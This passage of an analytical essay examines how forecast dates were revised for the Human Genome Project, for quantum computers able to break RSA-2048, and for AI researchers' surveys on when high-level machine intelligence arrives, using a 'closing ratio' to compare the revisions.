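Strictly speaking, 2003 was a *target date*, a date that an organization commits to or hopes for rather than the one it thinks most likely. The project's leaders called the goal "audacious" and pointed out that 2003 was the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. An anniversary can be a good reason to choose a target, but it doesn't affect how fast anyone can sequence DNA.

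A target can also cause the speed-up it appears to predict. Suppose a laboratory will finish in 2005 with the machines it has, or in 2003 with twice as many. Funders will buy the extra machines only if the director announces 2003, so the laboratory will meet whichever of the two dates she announces. Finishing in 2003 would therefore be little evidence of her foresight. If she had earlier announced 2005, moving the date to 2003 would raise her closing ratio above 1 without any technical news.

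The genome project went much the same way after 1998. After committing to the dates, Collins's staff drew up milestone charts, and Collins held a conference call with the heads of the five main centers every Friday. Waterston's laboratory employed 200 people in shifts and ran 19 hours a day. These measures all brought completion closer without requiring a discovery.

Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars may be targets too, and they attracted money and engineers but weren't met. The genome project probably differed because by 1998 researchers already knew how to sequence most of the genome, so adding machines produced more sequence. Nobody knew how to build a car that could drive itself everywhere, and spending more on an unsolved problem doesn't bring such predictable progress. A target date is therefore most likely to be self-fulfilling when the remaining work is mostly a matter of scale.

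A target date can also stay the same when expectations change. A manager who privately expects to finish in 2003 may keep promising 2005 to win praise for finishing early and avoid trouble with Congress for finishing late. Collins titled another article from the autumn of 1995 *Ahead of schedule and under budget*, but he did not change the finish date. His caution may not have been tactical, though. According to Lambright, he worried in those years that sequencing was not getting faster and cheaper as quickly as he had hoped.

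### How much of the genome counts as finished

The finish date also depends on what people agree to call complete. The White House (2000) called the June 2000 draft the "first survey" of the genome. The draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part and had about 150,000 gaps. Lambright writes that everyone understood this finish line to be artificial. By April 2003 the sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing part with fewer than 400 gaps, but Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed* (2003) still described it as "not completely complete". These percentages exclude long, highly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not read reliably. The 2003 sequence covered about 92% of all human DNA. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the remaining 8% in 2022, apart from the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023.

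| What counts as finished | Reached | Closing ratio from 1990 to completion |
|---|---|---|
| A draft of 90% of the gene-containing part | June 2000 | 1.6 |
| 99% of the gene-containing part, at high accuracy | April 2003 | 1.2 |
| Every base from end to end | 2022 | 0.5 |

So the forecast of 2005 was either more than five years too late or about 16 years too early. The project's leaders chose the middle definition in the 1998 plan, where "finished" meant the part of human DNA that laboratories could stably copy and sequence with current technology, so a region that nobody could read in 2003 did not count as missing. Goodman reports that several members of the advisory committee feared that, without a more detailed definition, the leaders could simply declare the genome complete in 2003.

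The leaders kept the limit of one error in 10,000 bases throughout, and the final sequence met it, so it would be unfair to say they met the date by lowering the standard. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, said in 2003 that its members hadn't been sure even one error in 1,000 was possible. But the definition did determine which difficulties the project could leave to others, and this matters when comparing the 1990 and 1998 dates.

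### Whether the date gave earlier warning than the sequencing figures

Comparing sequencing output with the plan could have shown in 1995 that the work was running ahead, three years before the official finish date moved. The 1993 plan called for 80 million bases across all organisms by the autumn of 1998. By late 1995 the roundworm team alone had sequenced almost 28 million and was adding 14 million a year. At that rate it would have reached about 70 million by the deadline. The laboratories together ended up with 291 million.

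That comparison did not show that the whole genome would be finished early. In 1993 Collins had said that sequencing needed to become 100 times faster to meet even the 2005 deadline, and the roundworm team's sevenfold gain was far short of that. To predict an early finish in 1995, an observer would have had to bet that the growth would continue, as Waterston did.

The revision was more useful for predicting what came next. The largest increase in output followed the 1998 plan and was hard to predict from counts of bases sequenced up to that October. The new date was a better guide because the people who set it were about to buy the machines and reorganize the work. But much of the same information was available from Celera's announcement and the Wellcome Trust's new funding in May, four months before the public project changed its date.

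## Quantum computers that break encryption: an annual panel and falling hardware estimates

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that is secure only while nobody can find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. The milestone is a quantum computer that can find them in less than 24 hours.

The Global Risk Institute, which studies risk in financial services, has published a survey of experts on quantum computers that can break encryption every year since 2019. Researchers also estimate how much hardware such a computer would need. These estimates don't come from opinion surveys and have fallen steeply, and we can compare the experts' revisions with them.

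### Who answers, and how the averages work

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked 32 experts from universities, companies and research centers how likely it was that somebody would build a quantum computer able to break encryption within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. The wording of the question has stayed the same in every edition. The report discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks. They therefore have a reason to stress the danger, but keeping the question unchanged limits how much this could affect the revisions.

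Respondents choose one of seven bands instead of a number. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, first using the lowest probability that fits each band and then the highest. These are the 2024 answers for "within 10 years":

| Answer | Low value | High value | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 7 |
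| About 50% | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 19% | 34% | 32 |

The gap between 19% and 34% comes from the width of the bands. An expert who means exactly 50% counts as 30% in the lower average and 70% in the higher one. The experts disagree with each other by much more than this gap.

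Mosca and Piani call the two averages "pessimistic" and "optimistic". In the mailing-list exchange *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, Bashiri and Bernstein (2025) discuss how such words mislead. A late quantum computer is bad for the people building it but good for security, so "low" and "high" are clearer labels.

The panel shrank from 46 respondents in 2021 to 40 in 2022, 37 in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Only 14 people answered all six surveys from 2019 to 2024.

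### "Within ten years" means a later year each time

The high reading for "within 10 years" was 27% in 2022, 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) presents the 34% as "up from 31%". The ten-year window runs to 2032 in the 2022 survey and to 2035 in the 2025 survey, so an expert who never changed her mind about the date would still give a higher answer each year, because the window moves towards years she thinks more likely.

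To see whether opinion has changed, we have to compare answers about the same calendar year. For example, the 15-year answer from 2019 and the 10-year answer from 2024 both concern 2034. When no answer falls on the year we want, we can draw a straight line between the two nearest ones. In 2023 the high readings were 11% for five years and 31% for ten, which gives 27% for nine years, or 2032. In 2024 they were 14% and 34%, which gives 26% for 2032. The probability for 2032 was therefore 27%, 27% and 26% in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the headline figure rose by seven points.

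The low readings can be compared over a longer period. The 2021 readings come from *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022), the 2022 readings from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (Global Risk Institute, 2022), and the newest from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani). The last two columns are based on the date when the average probability reaches 50%.

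| Survey | Within 10 years | By 2035 | By 2040 | Wait until 50% | Closing ratio since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17% | 34% | 58% | 17.4 years | – |
| 2022 | 10% | 23% | 48% | 18.4 years | −1.0 |
| 2024 | 19% | 23% | 43% | 17.6 years | 0.4 |
| 2025 | 28% | 28% | 51% | 14.8 years | 2.8 |

Between 2021 and 2025 the headline figure rose by 11 points, but the probability for 2035 fell by six. The 2035 probability dropped sharply in 2022, was no higher in 2024 than in 2022, and recovered about half the loss in 2025. The closing ratio for the four years is 0.65, so the forecast date moved later. No-news drift explains only about one point of the fall, because the 2021 panel gave such a machine only about a 2% chance of arriving within five years, and four years without one should have lowered the 2035 figure only slightly.

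The drop in 2022 may have occurred because the 2021 answers were unusually optimistic, as the Global Risk Institute later suggested. Some of the 2021 answers formed two clusters instead of one, as if part of the panel had been too optimistic, and the answers about funding also suggested excess optimism. Marin Ivezic's review *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) relays the newest edition's explanation that tighter venture capital and paused research programs after the pandemic temporarily lowered expectations. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered only after the drop.

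Changes in the panel's membership also affect its forecasts. In 2021 the whole panel's probability for the next ten years rose, but among the 21 experts who had answered all three surveys by then, it had fallen slightly from survey to survey. Mosca and Piani later shifted all their curves to calendar dates and found the surveys from 2019 to 2024 roughly compatible, especially among those who kept answering. They infer that the experts see steady progress. A closing ratio near 1 would fit that reading, but it would also fit experts who rarely reconsider their dates.

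### The jump in 2025

The 2025 edition reports that the experts believe the timeline has accelerated, and a comparison with the 2024 edition for the same target year, 2035, supports this. The high reading for ten years rose by 15 points, but about six of those came from the ten-year window ending a year later, which leaves a rise of about nine. The low reading rose by nine points, four of them from the later window, which leaves five.

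With 26 respondents, a few people could produce such a rise. Mosca and Piani point out that someone who thinks the probability is between 25% and 35% could reasonably tick either "under 30%" or "about 50%", and might switch from one survey to the next. Switching from the lower answer to the higher one adds 40 points to that person's high value and 25 to the low value. Six such switches would account for the whole rise on both readings. The loss of six respondents since 2024 could also have moved the averages.

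Ivezic, a consultant who promotes his own method of tracking the threat, raises the same doubts about small numbers and wide bands. He also overstates the jump by giving the 2024 low reading as 14%. The low reading in the 2024 report is 19%, and 14% is the high reading for its five-year forecast.

### The machine gets smaller on paper

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, which lose it easily. Engineers therefore combine many unreliable *physical* qubits into one reliable *logical* qubit, a technique called error correction. Estimates of the hardware needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen because newer designs correct errors with fewer physical qubits and factor the 2048-bit number in fewer steps.

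| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | – |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Less than a week |
| Pinnacle Architecture, early 2026 | Under 100,000 | – |

KPMG (2026) gives the first three qubit counts, and Martin Cid Magazine's *Shor's algorithm resource requirements for RSA-2048 fell by an order of magnitude* gives the eight-hour figure. The last figure comes from Ivezic, who notes that it depends on aggressive assumptions.

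The estimated hardware requirement halved about every 15 months from 2012 to 2019, and about every 17 months from 2019 to 2025. Gidney's 2025 estimate was therefore roughly in line with the earlier trend, though the drop looked dramatic. The next estimate cut the requirement tenfold in under a year, several times faster than the trend.

The 2025 estimate also reduces the number of qubits largely by allowing more time. At its limits of one million qubits and one week, the newer design uses a twentieth of the qubits but takes about twenty times as long. That comes to 168 million qubit-hours, compared with 160 million for the earlier design's 20 million qubits running for eight hours. The reduction is still valuable because waiting a week is easier than building 19 million more qubits. But a machine that needs up to a week might not meet the panel's milestone, which allows only a day.

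Experts disagree about how much the allowed running time matters. When Mosca and Piani asked in 2021 what would change if the machine could take a month to break the encryption, Klaus Mølmer and at least three others said they would expect it sooner. Daniel Gottesman thought that anyone who could break it in a month would soon be able to do so in a day, since most scaling problems would be solved by then and more machines could work in parallel.

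### Did the experts move first?

The panel's probability for 2035 was the same in 2022 and 2024. It rose in the 2025 survey, where experts cited Gidney's May 2025 paper as potentially transformative. The experts therefore revised their forecasts after the hardware estimate fell. The cut below 100,000 qubits came after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced their answers.

Some experts had hinted earlier that the timeline might shorten. In 2021 Dave Bacon expected algorithms and hardware to improve enough within ten years to make the machine less demanding. In the 2024 edition Elham Kashefi, chief scientist of Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre, wrote that better factoring circuits and error-correcting codes meant the timeline "could suddenly shift quickly". By 2022 the panel also included a co-author of the 20-million estimate. But none of this raised the panel's average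 for 2035 before 2025.

Besides Gidney's paper, respondents named progress with neutral atoms and Google's Willow processor, in which a logical qubit survived more than twice as long as the best physical one. The survey doesn't measure how much each development contributed to the rise.

The panel's revision was smaller than the trend in machine size would suggest. Leading machines had tens of qubits when the 2021 edition came out in January 2022, and the best had over a thousand by mid-2026. If machines keep growing tenfold every five years, a twentyfold cut in the number of qubits required saves about six and a half years. Yet the panel's 50% date came less than two years closer between 2024 and 2025, on both the low and the high reading. Perhaps most experts had expected the cut, as Bacon had, or were slow to take it in, or thought that the number of qubits was not the main obstacle. If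 they were slow, the date should move closer again in the next survey even without new results. But new estimates have been published since the last survey closed, so this effect will be hard to detect.

Gidney's result reduces the hardware needed to break encryption, so the forecast date can move earlier even if hardware development doesn't speed up. That distinction matters to anyone using forecast dates to detect acceleration, though not to people protecting secrets, because the savings can't be repeated once most of the waste in an algorithm is gone.

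### The machines that exist

Sceptics point to the small size of existing machines. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a June paper on the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, this year's best machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Gidney's design allows for up to a million physical qubits, 800 to 1,000 times as many. Even the design with under 100,000 could need nearly a hundred times as many as today's machines have.

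The gap is smaller when measured in logical qubits, partly because today's can't be nearly as well protected as those in Gidney's design. The method in one of the papers behind Gidney's estimate needs 1,730 logical qubits to factor a 2,048-bit number, only about 17 times today's hundred. But a machine with a hundred logical qubits and 1,200 physical ones has a dozen physical qubits to protect each logical qubit, while one with 1,730 logical qubits and a million physical ones would have almost 600.

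Theoretical estimates of the hardware needed also vary enormously with their assumptions. For elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic, *Quantum Horizon* gives a range of 0.5 million to 320 million physical qubits. Arqit's *Two Clocks* cites a preprint that estimates 26,000 for one standard curve, but warns that the preprint comes from a company that raised $300 million on the idea and withheld key details. A researcher can lower the number of qubits required by assuming better qubits than anyone has made, but part of the difficulty then shifts to making qubits that good.

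Some panellists are sceptics too. One respondent in 2024 put the chance at zero within five years and near zero within ten, but expected that progress might accelerate very suddenly at some point. Another, in 2022, looked at how long memory chips, Wi-Fi and other classical technologies had taken to mature and thought 20 to 30 years plausible. The 2024 edition also mentions a 2020 extrapolation of hardware progress by Sevilla and Riedel, who described their dates as more pessimistic than the panel's but broadly comparable.

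The sceptics are right that designing a smaller machine is not the same as building one, but counting the qubits in existing machines may give a late warning. Stephanie Simmons, a respondent who also works for a quantum computing company, argued in 2022 that the main challenge is making each additional good qubit cost almost nothing, and that the pace will change completely once somebody does this. Until then, qubit counts could stay low while researchers solve the most important problems, which would give people close to the work reason to revise their forecast dates before the machines grew.

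The panel asks the same question about RSA-2048 each year, which keeps its answers comparable, but a quantum computer could break other widely used encryption first. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that recent work makes 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048.

### Deadlines for replacing the encryption

Organizations can replace vulnerable encryption with methods that quantum computers are not known to break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing such methods in 2016 and issued the first standards for them in 2024. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Entrust's 2026 Report* gives the main international deadlines, and Ivezic describes the Canadian and European roadmaps that followed in 2025.

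| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Users of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption in the US and allied countries | Start phasing it out | 2030 |
| The same users | Stop using it | 2035 |
| Canadian federal departments | Draft a migration plan | April 2026 |
| Canadian federal departments | Finish high-priority systems | End of 2031 |
| Operators of critical infrastructure in the EU | Complete the change | End of 2030 |

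The 2025 roadmaps added earlier dates for the most important systems, within the overall limit of 2035. In a related change, the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on standards, will cut the maximum life of the certificates that identify websites from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Companies will have to renew certificates far more often, though the rule sets no date for a quantum computer.

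A precautionary deadline of 2030 or 2035 is the date by which people must finish in order to be safe if the machine comes early. It is closer to a target date than to a forecast that the machine will exist by then, and it depends on three things besides the machine's expected arrival.

When an organization must start changing its encryption depends partly on how long its data must stay secret, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. It also depends on how long the change will take. Under Mosca's rule, an organization is in danger if the years its data must stay secret plus the years it needs to change its systems exceed the years until the machine arrives. If records must stay secret for ten years, the change takes five and the machine comes in 2040, work has to start by 2025.

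Tolerance for risk also matters. On the low reading of the 2024 survey, the probability reaches 5% by 2029 but 50% only around 2041. Given that forecast, a government willing to accept at most a 5% risk would choose 2029, while one willing to accept a 50% risk would choose 2041. One respondent in 2021 thought even a 1% risk unacceptable for encryption.

A deadline can therefore move earlier because officials discover that the change takes longer than they expected or become more cautious, and later because organizations aren't ready, even if the machine is getting closer. The Entrust survey found only 38% of organizations worldwide actively preparing. A closing ratio calculated from such deadlines would measure policy as much as technology.

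In June 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put a code-breaking quantum computer 10 to 20 years away but still called for stronger federal leadership in preparing for it. *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report* praises the GAO's recommendations but argues that its forecast is too late. Yet by Mosca's rule, an agency whose records must stay secret for 15 years and whose systems take five years to change has no time to spare even if the machine is 20 years away.

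## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI researchers have forecast human-level AI in four surveys since 2016. Hundreds or thousands responded each time, compared with a few dozen experts on the quantum panel. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the surveys by contacting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it.

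| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Closing ratio since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 1.2 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 5 |

The first three dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the fourth survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That survey's dates appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

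The forecast date for HLMI barely moved for six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. Even the standstill before 2022 was a mild sign of progress, because a date 45 years away should drift later as years pass without HLMI. Six such years would have moved it from 2061 to 2064 under the equal-chance belief, and to 2067 under a constant hazard.

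The latest revision reached the public too late to be much of an early signal. AI Impacts released the December 2024 answers in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. In early 2026, RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still gave 2047 as the date from the most recent large survey.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

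OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the second and third surveys. In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also list rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation. The chatbots are the obvious explanation for the 13-year revision, but changes in the sample, the wording or the calculation could also have contributed.

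In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which nearly quadrupled the number of respondents. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The respondents' backgrounds could matter too, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But even replacing a sample that had none of these respondents with one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years.

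According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all of its questions were identical to those in the two earlier surveys.

The calculation also stayed much the same. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts first published the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after minor improvements to its code and data cleaning. That correction is as large as the entire revision from 2016 to 2022, but small compared with the 13-year revision that followed. Summarizing the answers differently could change the date much more. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, the median answer for when all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automated was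 100 years away, whereas the averaged curves gave 120 years.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. If opinion had not changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons (p = 0.0001).

A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader put the 2023 response rate at 15% and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. A reader of *2022 ai expert survey results* was similarly concerned that the previous survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. This is reassuring, but researchers can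 only compare groups by characteristics they know, and nobody knows what dates the other 85% would have given. If the same kind of people stay away each time, the bias largely cancels out when forecast dates are compared between surveys, but it wouldn't if ChatGPT changed who wanted to answer a survey about the future of AI.

Most of the 13-year shift therefore probably reflects a real change of opinion. The survey can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the publicity around it, because every respondent in 2023 had been exposed to both.

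Forecasts of when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as fold laundry or assemble Lego from instructions, moved far less. Forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11. The average date moved one year earlier, a closing ratio of 1.8.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over respondents' careers. It may be, although people also tend to remember recent advances better. Either way, the share rose by only four points between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. The share was highest in 2016, and the date barely changed over the next six years.

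### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents a question about occupations instead of tasks. *Full automation of labor* means that machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people, again whether or not anyone uses them. In 2023 the forecast dates for the two questions were 69 years apart, though they should be close together, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

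| Surveys | Every task (HLMI) | Closing ratio | Every occupation | Closing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2061 → 2060 | 1.2 | 2136 → 2164 | −3.7 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2060 → 2047 | 11 | 2164 → 2116 | 39 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2047 → 2042 | 5 | 2116 → 2098 | 16 |

The gap of 69 years is larger than any revision in the table. Respondents were assigned one of the two questions at random, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. It is a *framing effect* if respondents understood both questions to describe the same event, but they may not have. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking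 about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant.

The preprint suggests two more reasons. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. A review by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models, makes the second mistake when it describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

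The answer format affects the forecast date even when the milestone is the same. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, HLMI was 17 years away according to answers in the first format and 34 according to answers in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. If they had used only the second format in one survey and only the first in the next, the forecast date could have moved about 17 years closer even if nobody had changed their mind.

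AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a median year alone. Its summary pools forecasts for tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range reflects the uncertainty about the date better than a single year would. Measuring a revision would require calculating both ends of the range the same way for every survey.

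### Whether the revisions are more reliable than the dates

Revisions to either date can be informative even if nobody knows whether to believe 2047 or 2116, as long as the question wording distorts the answers in the same way in each survey.

Since 2022, forecasts for the two questions have changed by similar proportions, though not by similar numbers of years. In 2022, the forecast date was 38 years away for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 142 years away for full automation of labor. The next revisions, of 13 and 48 years, were both 34% of the earlier wait. In the following interval, the revisions were 21% and 19%. Asking about full automation of labor instead of HLMI seems to make the wait about four times as long but barely affect the proportional change.

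The closing ratio does not show this agreement. It was 11 for one question and 39 for the other because the same percentage of a longer wait is more years. An ordinary change of opinion about a distant date can therefore produce a very large ratio. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, a ratio of about 2.6, but those two years were 29% of the wait. When milestones are at very different distances, it is fairer to compare revisions as shares of the earlier wait. Forecasts for the single tasks moved less even by this measure. Their average revision was one year, which would be an eighth of the wait for a task eight years away in 2022.

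Probabilities for a fixed year make the change easier to judge. In 2022 the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047. Without news, that probability should have fallen slightly over the next year, but it rose to 50%. A rise of 17 points is a considerable change of opinion, though it sounds less dramatic than a 13-year shift in the median date. The average curve is so flat that each percentage point moves the median by most of a year.

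Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. Depending on which question they followed, observers could have concluded that progress was slightly ahead of expectations or far behind them. Among individual occupations, the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but the date for AI researchers was earlier.

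Sarma and colleagues call the direction of the revisions robust across definitions and methods, which is true of the change from 2022 to 2023 but not of the six years before it. The agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power is also weaker evidence than it appears. Sarma and colleagues argue that it strengthens the signal because the methods are independent, but the people behind all three saw the same chatbots, and many of them read one another's forecasts.

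### Catching up with the present

AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire in the later ones, whether or not AI could already do it. In October 2023 the list still included writing a good history essay for a high school class and writing simple Python code from a specification, though most people would have agreed by then that chatbots could do both.

The method can't record that AI has already mastered a task. Respondents say how many years remain, or how likely the task is to become feasible within a given number of years. The fitted curve starts at the time of the survey, so its 50% date always falls later. If AI mastered a task in 2020, the calculation gives a date after mid-2022 in one survey and after October 2023 in the next, so the forecast date can move later even though the task has been achieved. This may help explain why later surveys gave later dates than the 2016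 survey for 15 of its 18 tasks, although the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier. Other tasks probably got later dates because AI hadn't achieved them by the dates first forecast.

Researchers also disagree about what AI can do now. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. All the respondents could look at the same systems, so part of the disagreement about dates is a disagreement about what current systems can do.

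An expert who underrates today's systems forecasts too late a date, then moves it earlier when she learns what they can do. Suppose research on some technology began in 2010, and in 2022 she thinks a fifth of the work is done. At that pace the rest will take another 48 years, so her date is 2070. Then she tries a chatbot and realizes that a quarter of the work was already done by 2022. At that pace the rest will take 36 years from 2022, so her date becomes 2058. Raising her estimate of the work done by five percentage points moved the date 12 years earlier, although the work went at the same speed throughout.

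Some researchers may forecast roughly by extrapolating from past progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked directly.

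Part of the 2023 revision was probably this kind of catching up. The language models behind ChatGPT had been improving for several years, but researchers in other branches of AI may not have paid close attention to them until they were widely used. If so, the closing ratio of 11 includes progress that was made before mid-2022 but attributed to the 15 months after it. Averages react to news with a delay, so some of the five-year revision in 2024 may also be a late response to the first chatbots.

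If catching up were the main cause, the revisions should shrink once every researcher knows the systems well. They did shrink, from 34% of the wait to 21%. But fewer good surprises in the second year would have the same effect, and two intervals are too few to distinguish the explanations.

### New samples and returning panels

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its samples keep up with a fast-growing field but can't show how many researchers changed their minds. As in the fusion survey, newcomers can move the average date even if nobody revises a forecast.

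Researchers can also leave the population that AI Impacts samples. For the 2024 survey, it sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers may well expect HLMI earlier than academics do. If so, their growing absence made the 2024 date too late and the latest revision too small.

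In a *returning panel*, the same people answer each time. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* included a small one. AI Impacts explains in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data could not be compared with AI Impacts' own. But a member of that team pointed out in a comment under *2022 ai expert survey results* that people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the same question again. Their answers can be compared, though there are far fewer of them.

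The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to question participants repeatedly. The institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI and later checks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The experienced forecasters include *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

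The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

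The condition makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. An expert who gives these answers puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so her median date without the condition is later than 2050.

It can also make a revision misleading. Suppose another expert gives 35% to AGI by 2050, 35% to the years from 2050 to 2100, and 30% to later or never. Her conditional median is 2050. If she then moves ten points from "later or never" to the 2090s, she has raised her probability of AGI this century without lowering it for any earlier year. But her conditional median moves past 2050, because she now gives 80% to arrival before 2100, and only 35 of those 80 points fall before 2050.

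The experts' date is eight years later than the 2042 from AI Impacts' last survey, even though the panel's definition of AGI leaves out manual work. The panel, the AI Impacts survey and the Cybernews poll had different respondents and definitions, so the differences between their dates don't measure changes of mind. Treating the panel and the AI Impacts survey as one series would give a closing ratio of about −5, which might be misread as a collapse in progress. Measuring from the same AI Impacts survey to the Cybernews poll, whose median answer is around 2029, would give the opposite impression, with a ratio of about 8.

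A returning panel has its own weaknesses. Members drop out, as many did from the quantum panel, and those who stay may get better at forecasting because they see their earlier answers scored. A panel's revision can therefore reflect practice as well as new information.

The scoring is still the panel's great advantage over a series that only asks about distant dates. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The public may be underestimating it even more, since it expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expects much less progress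 than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

If AI keeps advancing faster than experts forecast, their predicted dates should move earlier as they learn from their errors. An observer who knew about those errors could partly predict the revisions. But benchmark results don't determine how far the AGI date should move. An expert can underestimate the next test score and still correctly forecast AGI for 2050 if the tests leave out the hardest parts of professional work.

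## Crowd forecasts: general AI and a mathematics olympiad gold medal

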